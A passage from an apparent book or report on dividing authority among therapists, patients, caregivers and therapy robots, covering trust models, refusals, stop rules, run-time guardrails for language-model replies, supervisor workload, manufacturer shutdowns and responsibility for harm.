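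In 2021, Hebert Azevedo-Sa and colleagues proposed a model closer to what therapy needs, because it estimates trust separately for each task. Every task requires some level of ability. The robot keeps a range of plausible abilities for each person and narrows it as it sees them succeed or fail. Its trust in a person is the probability that their ability meets the task's requirement.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, deciding whether the man may exercise again after pain requires an ability of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. The robot estimates his wife's ability at between 0.2 and 0.8 and the physiotherapist's at between 0.6 and 1, with every value in each range equally likely. Its trust in the wife is (0.8 − 0.7) / 0.6, or about 17 percent, and its trust in the physiotherapist is (1 − 0.7) / 0.4, or 75 percent. For a task that requires only 0.1, such as saying whether he is in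 the room, its trust in both is 100 percent.

In an online experiment, Azevedo-Sa's team tested how well the model predicted people's trust, but they tested the robot's trust in people only in simulation. *Toward Mutual Trust Modeling in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2020) notes that researchers rarely address robots' trust in people, and argues against models that treat the robot's trust and the human's as the same thing. Nobody seems to have tested a model of a robot's trust in people in therapy.

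Therapy would be a difficult place to start using estimates of how reliable each person's instructions are. To update an estimate, the software must find out whether an instruction was right, and often nobody can say whether the therapist should have waited five seconds longer before prompting. A robot that mistakenly lowered its estimate for the therapist could also begin to discount instructions from the person whose job is to correct it. It would be safer to use the estimate only to decide when to ask "are you sure?", and never to reduce anyone's authority to instruct the robot.

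### Obeying, asking, refusing and stopping

How the robot should respond to an instruction depends on which part of trust is in doubt. The table compares four responses to awkward instructions from the two invented cases.

| Instruction | Obey | Ask for confirmation | Refuse | Stop the activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The therapist taps "loud cheer" by mistake | The girl may panic | The therapist sees the slip | Blocks the cheer even if the therapist meant it | Ends the game over a slip |
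| Her father wants 15 rounds; the plan allows ten | She practises while tired | He says yes again | The limit holds, and he may be annoyed | She loses rounds she was allowed |
| The therapist taps "continue" after the girl turns away | Presses a child who may be refusing | The therapist looks up and decides | Software overrules the therapist | Ends a game she might have rejoined |
| The stroke patient says "stop" | Costs some practice | Can sound like an argument | Presses him against his will | Same as obeying |
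| He wants a tenth lift; his limit is nine | May hurt his shoulder | Shows that he means it, not that it is safe | He may do it anyway | He loses his other exercises |

Pressing the wrong button is a failure of attention, which asking for confirmation can fix. The robot shouldn't ask about every tap, but a rough calculation shows which ones to check. Suppose the tablet has ten buttons, one tap in 100 is a slip, and slips land on all the buttons equally often. Each button then gets one accidental tap in every 1,000 taps. If the therapist deliberately praises the girl 300 times in 1,000 taps, about one in 300 taps on "praise" is a slip. If they would deliberately choose the loud cheer for this girl only once in 1,000 taps, a tap on that button is as likely to be a slip as not. A single trust score for the therapist can't be used to distinguish these taps, because the same therapist made both.

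Asking the father, who is supervising a session at home, to confirm his instruction won't help, because he means what he says. He doesn't have the authority to give it, so the robot should refuse, and how it refuses may affect whether he keeps using it. *When Robots Say No* (Kuzmenko and Shvai, 2025) describes a simulation in which a robot can comply, refuse in four different ways, ask a clarifying question or propose a safer alternative. To make the simulated people react realistically, the researchers had participants rate a robot's responses to written scenarios. In one, a supervisor orders a robot to lift an overloaded crate. Participants trusted the robot most when it refused constructively, for instance by offering to fetch a dolly.

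At the drum, the robot might refuse constructively by saying, "The plan stops at ten rounds. I can play her song now and ask her therapist about more." It should not say that it can't play more rounds, because it can, and the father may find this out when the therapist raises the limit.

Action masking removes unsafe actions before the software chooses, and in the simulation it eliminated unsafe compliance. A limit in a therapy plan can work the same way. Kuzmenko and Shvai also let the robot's threshold for refusing vary with the person's mood and trust, which seems wrong for a therapy limit. The robot may need to speak more gently to a father when he is irritated, but his daughter needs the same limit whatever his mood.

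When the girl turns away and the therapist taps "continue", the therapist has the greater competence and standing to decide, but they may have tapped before seeing her turn away. The robot also can't tell whether she is refusing, resting or looking at something outside the window. It should pause, show the therapist "She turned away. Carry on?" and follow the answer.

Still, the therapist shouldn't be able to answer yes indefinitely. Slavkovik and colleagues argue that a user shouldn't be able to override a refusal that protects other people, because those people haven't consented to the risk. They were thinking of workers near an industrial robot, but a child whose therapist gives the orders is in a similar position. If the girl turns away a second time or covers her ears, the robot should end the round whatever the therapist taps. The therapist can still pick up the drum and carry on without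 the robot, so the treatment stays under human control.

### When the patient disagrees with the plan

The robot should obey at once when the stroke patient says "stop", without checking the instruction first. It can ask afterwards whether he is in pain, since his answer determines who needs to be told.

Public opinion is an uncertain guide to whose instructions a robot should follow. In *Ethics 4.0*, people without healthcare training judged a robot or human carer whose patient refused medication. They found it more morally acceptable to respect the refusal, and thought the carer who did so was warmer, but they rated the carer who put the patient's health first as more competent and trustworthy. Designing an exercise robot to seem trustworthy might therefore produce one that pressures patients to exercise after they have refused.

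His request for a tenth lift is harder to judge. Slavkovik and colleagues say that a blind person shouldn't be able to order a robot guide dog into the path of a car, but later say that people should be able to override refusals meant for their own safety. These answers may differ because of how certain and immediate the harm is. A tenth lift is much less dangerous than a car, and the man is an adult who knows how his arm feels.

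A patient whose plan stops at nine lifts can still do a tenth without the robot's permission, because the robot can only withhold its coaching. This makes the robot's refusal less intrusive. Refusing is also the right response, since the physiotherapist set the limit and the robot's praise would make exceeding it seem safe. The robot should say once that the plan stops at nine, offer to pass his request to the physiotherapist, and stay silent if he continues. If he has agreed to the recording, it should log the extra lifts. Several weeks of painless tenth lifts would be a good reason for the physiotherapist to raise the limit.

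*Socially Assistive Robots as Decision Makers in the Wild* (Ahmed, Cosio and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar idea from design workshops about robots for nature walks. In one concept, the robot advises the user not to walk on a frozen lake, doesn't nag when the user ignores the advice, and pulls the user out when the ice breaks. The robot on the kitchen table can't physically rescue the user, so its single warning has to be clear.

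Most disagreements will be milder. Shah, Lalwani and colleagues (2026), in *Informing Robot Wellbeing Coach Design through Longitudinal Analysis of Human-AI Dialogue*, studied 38 students who used a text-based wellbeing coach for a week. Thirty negotiated with it at least once, for example by saying that a deadline put them under pressure, and 30 accepted a suggestion outright at least once. Shah and colleagues recommend treating negotiation as engagement. The students had no severe depressive symptoms and were discussing everyday goals with software, but the advice also suits a man who offers to do six lifts instead of nine, because he is still taking part. The robot can agree to his offer without asking anyone.

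If his wife insists on all nine, the robot shouldn't lecture either of them. *Assistive robots for the social management of health* (2020) describes a NAO programmed to step in when a patient seemed embarrassed and the caregiver showed too little empathy. People who watched acted videos of it disliked most of its interventions, which sounded judgemental and commanding. The robot always addressed the patient, even though the caregiver could have changed instead. The paper suggests a subtle cue that lets the caregiver put things right. In the kitchen, the robot could tell the wife, "He has asked to stop at six today."

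### Anyone may stop the robot, few may extend what it does

These answers follow an asymmetric rule: anyone present may stop the robot, but only named people may make it do more than the plan allows. The reason is the difference in what a mistake costs. Let *q* be the chance that a stop is justified, *L* the cost of an unnecessary stop, and *S* the harm from ignoring a justified one. The robot should obey the stop when *qS* is greater than (1 − *q*)*L*, which means when

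*q* > *L* / (*L* + *S*).

With invented costs of 5 for lost practice and 100 for an injury, *q* only has to exceed about 5 percent. Almost anyone's "stop" is that likely to be justified, including a visiting neighbour's. Now let *r* be the chance that an extra set is safe, and *G* its benefit. The robot should agree only when

*r* > *S* / (*S* + *G*).

If the benefit is 2, *r* must exceed 98 percent. Few people can judge a recovering shoulder that well, so it matters a great deal who asks for an extension.

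An instruction to stop should skip the checks that other instructions go through. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a design that similarly separates urgent matters. Nine ethical rules constrain a humanoid robot that helps diabetes patients in a rehabilitation centre, but the robot's basic program handles severe physical problems outside those rules.

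Unnecessary stops add up. A man who ends every session halfway gets half his treatment, and he may be stopping because he is depressed. The loss *L* is small for one day but large over a month. The robot should still obey each stop, but report the pattern so the physiotherapist can talk to him about it.

If covering her ears always ends the game, the girl may start doing it whenever waiting gets difficult, and the therapy will have taught her to avoid the skill it was meant to build. Her therapist could therefore reasonably want the robot to continue. It would be better to pause for a short break, after which the therapist may invite her back, and to teach her an easier way to ask for one. This gives up some practice, but it avoids pressing her when she is truly distressed. Some therapists would set the balance differently.

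The right to stop the robot shouldn't extend to its calls for help. If the man falls and is embarrassed, he may tell the robot to stop calling his wife. If the girl has said that someone is hurting her, the person she named may press the stop button. Stopping the game should not cancel an alert or delete the record.

It also isn't always obvious what counts as more. A longer wait before the robot prompts the girl makes her task harder, even though it sounds like less activity. A shorter rest makes the man's task harder without adding a lift. For each setting, the clinic has to mark whether raising or lowering it is more demanding.

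The asymmetry also suggests when a robot may break its own rules. *Immune moral models?* argues that nobody can foresee every exception, so software needs some ability to break rules for people's benefit, as when a self-driving car crosses a double white line to avoid a crash. It also warns that breaking rules for every small gain would be reckless. Ramanayake and Nallur apply this idea to elder care in *Implementing Pro-social Rule Bending in an Elder-care Robot Environment*. Suppose the plan requires three reminders after a missed session, and the man says that his brother died that morning. The robot should drop the reminders. But it shouldn't add a set of exercises because he seems unusually strong, since the physiotherapist can approve that tomorrow and the delay would do little harm.

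### Matching help to need

Respecting a patient's wishes also means not helping too much. Wilson and Tickle-Degnen's paper in the *Proceedings of the Workshop on Social Robots in Therapy* turns this into a calculation. They put the person's need and the robot's assistance on the same scale, and have the robot choose the action *a* that minimises

|need − assistance(*a*)|.

They then estimate how well the robot has preserved the person's autonomy, meaning their freedom to decide and act for themselves:

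autonomy = (*c* − |need − assistance|) / *c*,

where *c* is the largest possible gap between the two. A perfect match gives 1. (The paper prints the first formula without the absolute value. Taken literally, that version would always choose the most help available, which is clearly not what they intended.)

In one example, an older adult sorts pills into a grid. After the first misplaced pill, the robot might estimate a need of 2 and give level 2 help by saying, "I think you made a mistake." If the person hesitates and looks at the robot, it raises its estimate to 3 and suggests moving the blue pill on Tuesday. On the nine-level scale, *c* would be 8, so giving level 9 help to someone whose need is 3 would score (8 − 6) / 8, or 0.25.

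The model gives a designer a reason to start with a hint, and it counts both too little and too much help as failures. Its weakness is that it relies on the robot's own estimate of need, which is based on the person's progress, the time since they last made any, their recent need, and signals such as a request or a confused look. Suppose the man pauses before a lift to get his grip right. His true need is 2, but the robot estimates 5 and gives level 5 help. The score is a perfect 1 because the formula uses the robot's estimate, but it would be 0.625 if the formula used his true need. A robot could therefore score perfectly all week even if it kept interrupting him when he only wanted more time.

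The formula also assumes that the person wants to finish the task. Wilson and Tickle-Degnen write that people should be free to choose how to do a task and even whether to do it, but if a man decided to skip the cup lift, the formula would register only a lack of progress, and the robot would give him more and more help. Wilson and Tickle-Degnen present the model as a first step, and a simple improvement would be to let the patient correct the estimate. Asking "Would you like a hint?" would interrupt him slightly, but his answer is better evidence than a pause. The therapist could check the estimates for patients who can't easily answer.

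### Whether the patient should know who is in control

A patient who wants to object to an instruction needs to know who gave it, but patients in Wizard of Oz sessions usually don't know.

Hiding the person who controls a robot is easiest to justify in short experiments. If a child knows that an adult is choosing the robot's words, the child may talk to the adult instead, and the researchers learn little about how children respond to a robot. Parents can consent beforehand, and the researchers can explain the deception an hour later. Therapy goes on for months, with no natural point for that explanation. The child is still deceived even if a parent consents, and a stroke patient might tell a robot things about his marriage that he wouldn't tell a stranger operating it. Adult patients should know before the first session that someone may be listening or speaking through the robot, and a light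 could show when someone is.

Knowing about the operator doesn't necessarily ruin the conversation. In Kawai and colleagues' study, students knew that a person might take over from the on-screen listener and still found that version more empathetic. But they were adults, and the robot's effect on a young child may depend more on the child believing that it acts on its own.

Supervised autonomy raises the same issue on a smaller scale whenever the therapist overrides the robot. Esteban and colleagues left open whether the child should see the override.

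When the child sees an adult override the robot to correct its mistakes, she knows whom to turn to if it treats her unfairly. Seeing these corrections may also keep her from trusting the robot too much.

Overriding the robot without the child noticing keeps its behaviour consistent, which may matter a lot if the child is autistic and finds unpredictable people difficult. A visible correction also interrupts the exercise. If the therapist contradicts the robot each time it misjudges a turn, the child may start looking to the therapist whenever the robot says to wait, and so stop practising with their partner in the game.

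Both sides have a point, because a therapist can hide a single correction without hiding that corrections happen. The therapist can tell the girl at the start, "I help the robot choose what to say," and then change its next sentence with a silent tap. The code words that DREAM considered are harder to defend, since the therapist would be putting on an act in front of her. Once the robot has wrongly told her that she didn't wait, it should correct the mistake openly by saying, "I got that wrong. You waited."

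The therapist could make open corrections less confusing by introducing the robot as a learner. In *Who's the Boss?*, Pu, Rogers and colleagues (2026) ran a design session with 17 children aged six to nine about when robots should take, share or give up control. The children accepted more autonomy from a robot acting as a teacher, and expected a robot they were mentoring to defer. They were older than the girl at the drum, and the study wasn't about therapy. Still, a robot introduced as a learner can be corrected in front of her without stepping out of its role, and the introduction is true if the robot's software does learn from corrections.

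## Robots that act without a therapist approving each action

When the robot misjudges the girl's turn at the drum, her therapist is there to correct it. The stroke patient's physiotherapist sees him once a week and isn't present for Tuesday's session at home, so she can influence that session only beforehand.

Under authority given in advance, a therapist sets the goals, limits and content of a session beforehand, the robot runs the session, and a human reviews it later or stays on call. The therapist approves a range of actions instead of each one, for example any four of eight exercises with no more than nine lifts each. Nobody sees the robot's proposals before it acts on them, so either the plan has to rule out bad ones or the software has to detect that something is wrong. Under passive acceptance, a therapist who is watching at the right moment can still catch a bad proposal.

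### Why homes and conversation push towards it

Robots act without a therapist approving each action at home because no therapist is present. A physiotherapist who watched every home session by video couldn't treat more patients than she does in the clinic.

Conversation adds the problem of speed. *Towards Emotion Co-regulation with LLM-powered Socially Assistive Robots* cites research showing that people usually answer each other within about 300 milliseconds. A supervisor needs around four seconds just to read a sentence of 15 words, so approving each line would make the robot more than ten times slower to answer than a person. When a language model words the replies, the therapist can approve the rules for them in advance but not the replies themselves. (Some laws also restrict therapy by software, whatever rules it follows.)

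### Early systems that ran a plan

NAOTherapist, which researchers at Carlos III University of Madrid developed in the mid-2010s, coached arm exercises for children with cerebral palsy or a nerve injury from birth. The clinician entered each child's treatment goals and restrictions. Planning software chose exercises to fit these, and a second layer of software ran the session and changed the plan when something unexpected happened. The NAO robot held a pose, the system used a depth camera to compare the child's arms with it, and the robot showed the child what to correct. The first evaluation involved well over 100 healthy schoolchildren but only three patients, so it is better evidence of whether children will follow such a robot than of whether their arms improve.

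Exercise suits this arrangement because a clinician can state a pose as joint angles with a margin of error. A good conversation is harder to define, so the early autism systems used games with right answers.

In 2018 Brian Scassellati and colleagues at Yale University reported on 12 autistic children, aged six to 12, who had a robot at home for a month. For 30 minutes a day, child, caregiver and robot played games about emotions in stories, other people's viewpoints and the order of events. The software set the difficulty based on the child's past performance. A clinician assessed the children at four points, and their joint attention with adults improved even when the robot wasn't there. Behavioral Health News' *The Benefits of Robotics and AI for Children and Behavioral Health* presents the result as a promising sign for robots. But the study had no control group, and the sessions gave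 each child about 15 hours of structured play with a caregiver, which might have helped without a robot.

Caitlyn Clabaugh and colleagues at the University of Southern California let the software learn during treatment. In *Long-Term Personalization of an In-Home Socially Assistive Robot for Children With Autism* (2019), 17 children aged three to seven played number games with a robot at home for about a month. Reinforcement learning adjusted how hard the games were and how much feedback the robot gave, and every child improved at the skills practised in the games. The designers had limited what the robot could try, so learning by trial and error, usually a poor method with patients, could at worst lead it to set a sum that was too hard.

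### Current systems with language models and web applications

Kian, Ignatova and colleagues (2026), in *A Deployable Architecture for Robot-Mediated Tasks (DART)*, moved most of the choices out of the robot. A website on the user's own computer runs the session, shows the exercises and collects the answers. It sends commands through a cloud service to a cheap robot, Blossom, which speaks, moves and reports back when it has finished or failed. The team used the system for homework from cognitive behavioural therapy, a talking therapy in which people learn to examine and change the thoughts and habits that keep a problem going. The users were university students with raised anxiety.

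In a single laboratory session, 103 participants reported less stress, anxiety and negative mood at the end than at the start. They rated the system 78.9 out of 100 on a standard usability scale, and four people who then used it at home for six weeks rated it 87.5. The usability scores are good, but lower stress after one session is weak evidence that the system works as treatment, since sitting quietly with a worksheet might have the same effect. The structured curriculum is useful for dividing authority because a therapist could read the exercises before the first session, and people can reorder them while the robot is in use.

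The robot in *Towards Emotion Co-regulation* had much more freedom in what it said, but researchers decided when it spoke. The robot, MiRo-E, looks like a small animal and sat between a parent and child while they built a LEGO set under time pressure. The two pairs were a mother with a ten-year-old girl with ADHD and a father with a ten-year-old autistic girl. The researchers watched from outside the room. When they saw something like an argument, they triggered one of five interventions, such as a breathing exercise. A language model worded the robot's side of the conversation from a prompt the researchers had written in advance.

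The paper calls this supervised autonomy, but it describes no way for anyone to veto a sentence. Humans chose when the model intervened and on what topic, and its words went straight to the family. The model was off between interventions, so when the autistic girl once tried to wake the robot by saying "Miro, can you talk to me? I am stressed", whether she got an answer depended on someone outside the room.

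Both parents said that the robot made them more attentive to their child's feelings, and three of the four participants later took deep breaths without prompting. However, the software had trouble with three-way conversations because it couldn't identify who was speaking. When the daughter answered a question meant for her father, the robot continued as if it were talking to him. A therapist who writes instructions for "the parent" and "the child" is relying on the robot to distinguish between them.

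### How a run-time observer checks what the robot is about to say

A run-time observer is a separate program that checks a robot's proposed words or actions against set rules during the session and can block or change them. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026) describe one, the Grounded Observer, in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*. They took the idea from robots that could physically injure people. Engineers rarely trust a learned controller alone on such robots, so they add a monitor that checks each command before it reaches the motors and substitutes a safe one if necessary.

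In the ideal version, *s* is the situation so far, including the whole conversation, and *a* is something the robot might say. The next situation is *f*(*s*, *a*, *ξ*), where *ξ* stands for everything the software can't predict, mainly how the person will react. If *S* is the set of acceptable situations, the robot may choose only from

*A*(*s*) = {*a* : *f*(*s*, *a*, *ξ*) is in *S* for every possible *ξ*}.

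In other words, the robot may say something only if no reaction to it could take the session outside acceptable limits. Nobody can calculate this for a conversation with a human being, so the observer works with an approximation:

1. The base model, usually a language model, proposes a reply.
2. The observer measures features of the reply and of the conversation so far, such as length, tone, repetition and how frustrated the person seems.
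3. Each rule compares these features with a required level and returns the size of any shortfall, with a reason.
4. A tolerance for each rule determines whether the shortfall is acceptable.
5. An acceptable reply goes to the robot, perhaps with advice to the base model for next time. Otherwise the base model has to try again, using the reason as guidance. If it keeps failing, the robot can redirect the session with a prepared fallback.

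In an example from Ramnauth and colleagues, a reply must score at least 0.50 for empathy whenever the person seems frustrated, and the software estimates this person's frustration at 0.82. A reply that scores 0.21 falls short by 0.29, and one that scores 0.47 falls short by 0.03. With a tolerance of 0.05, the robot says only the second reply. With a tolerance of 0.01, the base model has to rewrite both. The stricter tolerance is useful only if the software can measure empathy to within a few hundredths, which seems doubtful.

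The rules can also take into account what happened earlier in the session. "Try one more" is harmless encouragement the first time, but it is pressure after the stroke patient has refused three times. An observer that counts refusals can block the robot's fourth attempt, which a filter that checks each sentence separately would allow.

To catch some failures, the software would need to predict how the conversation might continue. Suppose a user says that nobody would care if they disappeared, and the base model suggests a good night's rest. The reply is polite and mentions nothing dangerous, so it might pass every rule. Ramnauth and colleagues propose having a second model simulate what the person might say next, so that the observer can reject replies that tend to lead to a crisis. They present this as an extension and didn't include it in the systems they describe.

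Ramnauth and colleagues state that their framework "does not provide absolute formal guarantees". The observer evaluates each reply using features that people chose and sensors that may be wrong. If the software can't detect distress, a rule about distress never takes effect, and nobody can tell from the log that it should have.

### Results from small talk, homes and a school

The team first used the observer for small talk, which language models are bad at. In *More than Chit-Chat*, Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2024) had three volunteers chat with three models instructed to be a friendly companion. As the conversations went on, the replies became longer, more detailed and less coherent. The researchers then added an observer to one of the models, GPT-3.5. Of 250 replies, the observer let 106 through with advice for next time and sent 14 back for rewriting.

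Next, 25 people talked to Jibo, an 11-inch tabletop robot, with and without the observer. Without it, 21 complained about the replies, one saying it was "like speaking to a wall". With it, 23 praised the replies, for example as relevant or natural. A hundred people who watched videos online rated the observer version between 1.0 and 1.8 points higher on ten-point scales. This is fair evidence that the observer improves conversation, but the researchers made rewriting partly random to avoid keeping people waiting, so they deliberately let through some replies that broke the rules. That is acceptable when a reply is merely long-winded, but a rule about pain would have to apply every time.

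In *A Robot-Assisted Approach to Small Talk Training for Adults with ASD*, Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2025) placed the robot in the homes of 25 autistic adults, aged 18 to 68, for about a week each. Each participant chose a daily training window of up to three hours, during which the robot held several short conversations and then told the user what had gone well and what to work on. If the camera and microphone suggested that the user had company, the robot skipped the conversation. The 2026 paper concludes that the most important safety measure at home was often for the robot to do nothing.

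Over 281 hours, the observer sent back 65 percent of the base model's first attempts, mostly for being too long. It also sent back the second attempt for 21 percent of all replies and the third for 1 percent. A human supervisor in its place would have had to reject thousands of attempts. These rates aren't comparable with the 14 in 250 from the earlier study, where rewriting was deliberately rare.

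The participants started 34 percent of conversations in the first session and 64 percent in the last. They made eye contact in 24 percent of their turns at first and 51 percent at the end. Ramnauth and colleagues avoid strong claims about these increases because the study had no control group and people may just have got used to the robot. The study also didn't measure whether anyone talked more easily to other people. In interviews, one participant reported using the robot's advice with coworkers, and some parents said they had noticed better turn-taking or more talk at the dinner table.

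The third deployment was in a public school, which Ramnauth's *Building Intelligent Robots for Social Therapy* places in New York City. The robot spent a month in the room where staff bring children who are too upset to stay in class. It offered breathing exercises, drawing, storytelling and small talk. Each activity had its own software observer, and a higher-level observer decided when to start, switch or stop activities. The researchers wrote the content as templates, so the software mostly controlled timing. It might interrupt a child who was stuck on one subject and move to a breathing exercise, and it stopped asking questions if a child kept refusing to answer.

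The 2026 paper gives no figures on how quickly the children calmed down, so the school deployment shows that the design can run in a difficult place, but not yet that it helps. Ramnauth and colleagues similarly present all three deployments as demonstrations, not as proof that an observer beats other methods.

### Who writes the rules

An observer moves the therapist's authority into a list of rules, so it matters who writes the list. In the small-talk system, the researchers took the general norms from linguistics: be brief, be pleasant, avoid detail, and stay on topic. They set the limit on detail from how the three volunteers in their first study had talked.

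The home study applied the same measures to what the autistic participants said. The robot advised them to be briefer in 27 percent of sessions and less specific in 37 percent. Most of the remarks the observer marked as too specific came after the third session, and the researchers suspect that participants had become comfortable enough to talk about their interests. If so, the robot was correcting them for being more engaged in the conversation. A speech therapist might soon have noticed this and relaxed the rule.

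The participants' goals are a better justification for the rules than the volunteers' habits. The team surveyed 50 autistic adults before building the trainer, and 48 said they wanted to improve skills close to small talk. Twelve were wary of having the robot at home, one because other people might overhear, and their worries led to the rules about when it may speak. *Designing Social Robots for Social-Cognition Training with Autistic Adults* (2026) cites earlier work in which autistic adults raised more concerns about robot-assisted training than other groups did, although their overall acceptance was similar. It recommends involving autistic adults as evaluators throughout the design. They could also help decide which rules the robot should have, including whether more eye contact should be a goal at all.

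The physiotherapist should write the robot's rules about exercise and pain, which might include a ban on calling pain normal. The stroke patient should write the rules about its manner, and he might forbid it to call him "champ". Neither of them can easily test whether the software obeys, so before the first session the clinic could run a few hundred typed remarks through the system, including complaints of pain in the words patients use, and read the robot's replies.

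### Who hears of a breach

In the home study, the software checked the camera, the microphone and the link to the robot before each session, and the size of the recordings after each day. It emailed the results to the researchers. Ramnauth and colleagues describe no similar message about what participants said, although some talked about bullying at work or a death in the family. A researcher who corrected the transcripts would have come across these remarks, but possibly weeks later.

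A wordy reply that the observer caught can wait a week without harm. For breaches like this, the therapist needs only a count for each rule, since a sudden rise may mean that the patient or the model has changed. If a patient mentions suicide or the robot runs out of acceptable replies, the decision can't wait for the weekly review. The software should stop the exercise and, as the deferral rule requires, hand the decision to someone who has agreed to be on call. If nobody has agreed, the clinic should tell the patient that it has arranged only a weekly review.

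### How many robots one therapist can watch

Being on call for one patient at a time saves the therapist little, so clinics will want one therapist to cover several robots. In 2003 Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed a simple way to estimate the limit. If a robot can run unattended for a time *U* and each intervention takes a time *V*, one person can handle at most

(*U* + *V*) / *V*

robots. With 60 seconds unattended and 20 seconds per intervention, the ceiling is 80 / 20 = 4. The therapist spends 20 seconds with the first patient, and in the 60 seconds before that robot needs help again, there is just time for three others.

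The ceiling assumes that the robots need help in perfect rotation, which won't happen with real patients. If both times instead vary randomly around the same averages, requests for help will overlap and patients will have to wait. We can model this variation with an exponential distribution, as engineers usually do for telephone calls.

| Robots per therapist | Calls that come while the therapist is busy | Average wait |
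|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None |
| 2 | 25 percent | 5 seconds |
| 3 | 47 percent | 12 seconds |
| 4 | 65 percent | 21 seconds |

A man resting his arm between sets can wait 21 seconds, but the five-year-old at the drum probably can't, so two robots may be the practical limit for children like her. Even that is optimistic, because the therapist also has to work out what has been happening at the next table. If this takes ten seconds, each intervention effectively lasts 30 seconds, and the maximum number of robots falls from four to 90 / 30 = 3.

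Patients also affect each other. If one child in a group starts crying, the others may become upset within seconds, and all the robots call the therapist at once. The formula also counts only the problems that a robot detects. A therapist working at the ceiling has no time to look around the room for signs of distress, such as a wince, that the sensors didn't detect.

At home, the intervals between therapist interventions are longer. If each robot runs for 30 minutes between five-minute interventions, one remote therapist could cover seven patients. But a patient who falls while the therapist is on the phone to someone else could wait up to five minutes, so emergencies need a separate line.

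### The caregiver as supervisor

The person nearest the robot at home is usually a relative who knows the patient well. When one man in the home trial mentioned feeding his cat, Cheddar, the robot started asking about cheeses. His mother told the researchers that he often got confused, and sometimes frustrated, when it misunderstood him. She knew what had gone wrong but had no obvious way to tell the robot that Cheddar was a cat, because the researchers had built the system to run without anyone adjusting it. Eight other participants had similar trouble. A box where relatives can enter names would be a simple improvement, and it would give them no power over the treatment.

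Training is a bigger gap. No researcher entered the participants' homes, and the robot came with written and video instructions for setting it up. Setup instructions don't teach a caregiver when to stop the robot. The stroke patient's wife first needs to see what a harmful lift looks like, ideally with her husband's arm and the physiotherapist beside her, and to practise stopping the robot. Otherwise she may trust it too much, as some parents in earlier studies may have done.

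Caregivers also get tired. A caregiver who sits in on half an hour a day gives up 15 hours a month, on top of the care they already provide. Most will start to use the time for something else, so it would be unrealistic to design a robot that is safe only while a caregiver is watching.

Caregivers who take part in the session have even less attention to spare. The parents in the MiRo-E study were racing to finish a LEGO set, and when the robot acknowledged the father's effort, he answered, "Finally, you notice me! Yes! I am also stressed." Both parents still explained the robot's questions to their daughters, and the father drew his daughter back to the task when the robot distracted her. Nobody had assigned them this supervisory work. But a parent who is stressed and busy with the task is in a poor position to judge whether the robot's advice about their child is sound.

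It seems best to ask caregivers only to start the session, stop it, and call a named professional, which they can do even when tired. The clinic should also let them skip a day without explaining why. When the patient is an adult, the clinic shouldn't assume that the caregiver is in charge. The autistic adults in the home study chose their own training hours, and caregivers joined the interviews only if the participant agreed.

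### The manufacturer's hidden authority

The company that makes the robot can overrule everyone else. It can change what the robot says through an update, or end the treatment by switching off a server, even if it doesn't know that a particular patient exists.

*What Happens When a Kid's Robot Best Friend Dies?* (Rowlands, 2026) summarises and quotes Sara Harrison's MIT Technology Review report on Moxie, a small blue robot that the American company Embodied sold for children. In 2024 Embodied announced that it would close. Moxie depended on outside servers that the company could no longer pay for, so the robots in people's homes would stop working. One parent wrote, "My autistic child is devastated". Another hoped that the company would at least allow a couple of days to say goodbye.

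Therapists prepare a child for the last session over several weeks, particularly a child who finds sudden change hard. With Moxie, however, the company's finances determined when treatment ended. Something similar happened with Jibo, the robot in the Yale studies, whose original maker failed and told owners in 2019 that the servers would shut down.

Research systems have the same weakness. The home trainer for autistic adults sent conversations to GPT-3.5 in the cloud, because the team couldn't run that model locally and judged the open alternatives of the time too immature or too demanding for a small computer. If the provider replaces the model, the replies change, but the system's rules were tuned to correct the old ones. DART also needs its cloud services, although its design lets a team swap one language model for another. The MiRo-E team ran a small model on its own computers to comply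 with data protection rules. Their robot therefore doesn't depend on a distant server, but it is somewhat slower and can handle a somewhat narrower range of conversation.

Before buying a robot, a clinic can find out what it does without an internet connection, in case the company behind it goes bankrupt. If the robot could still demonstrate the exercises and count lifts, the stroke patient would still get most of the treatment. The contract should also require notice before an update changes the robot's behaviour, so that the therapist can repeat the tests and refuse the new version if it fails them. For a child, the notice has to be long enough for a proper last session.

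## Responsibility for a bad decision and what the law requires

Suppose a software update changes how the kitchen robot estimates fatigue, and the next morning the stroke patient hurts his shoulder on the ninth lift. The manufacturer wrote the update, the clinic let the robot install it, the physiotherapist set the limit at nine lifts, and his wife had a stop button but was in the garden. The person with authority over a choice can be different from the person responsible for its result, so knowing who was allowed to choose the ninth lift doesn't tell us who should answer for the injury.

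A human override seems to settle the matter. For a robot that works under a therapist's veto, the argument goes:

1. The therapist could have stopped the robot's action.
2. Whoever could have stopped a harmful action answers for it.
3. Therefore the therapist answers for it.

### Could the therapist have stopped it?

The therapist could have stopped any action for which the tablet had a button, but only in a weak sense. In a stronger sense, they could have stopped it only if a competent therapist in the same position would have had a fair chance to notice the problem and act. The argument depends on the stronger sense, because it's unfair to blame someone for not pressing a button when they had no fair chance to do so.

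Short time windows often take away the therapist's chance to object. When the robot mistakenly corrected the girl who had stopped her own hand, it used eight words, which take about two seconds to read. A window of two or three seconds would have left the therapist at most one second to object.

More time doesn't help if the software's reasoning is hidden. If the physiotherapist missed the man's wince and the screen shows only "two more", even ten seconds will give her no reason to object. If it also showed "pain not measured", she would at least know what to check for herself.

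When a therapist passively accepts proposals, their veto means that, in the weak sense, they could have stopped all 200 in a session, though they may have chosen only ten. If that were enough to make the therapist responsible for every bad action, they would still be responsible if the manufacturer sold much worse software, and the manufacturer would have little reason to improve it.

The second premise is also flawed, because other people could have stopped the action too. The manufacturer could have tested the update, and the clinic could have refused it or paid for a second therapist. Even if both premises were true, they would show only that the therapist is one of several people responsible. The usual conclusion, that the therapist alone is responsible, also requires that the last person able to act bears sole responsibility. That is hard to defend, because a garage that fitted faulty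 brakes is not excused when the driver brakes late. Blake's (2020) proposal for regulating care robots in the United States likewise assigns separate tasks to manufacturers, government agencies, and the providers and institutions that use the robots.

### The moral crumple zone

When technology fails, people often blame the last human involved, even if that person had limited control over the failure. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because taking the blame protects the technology's reputation.

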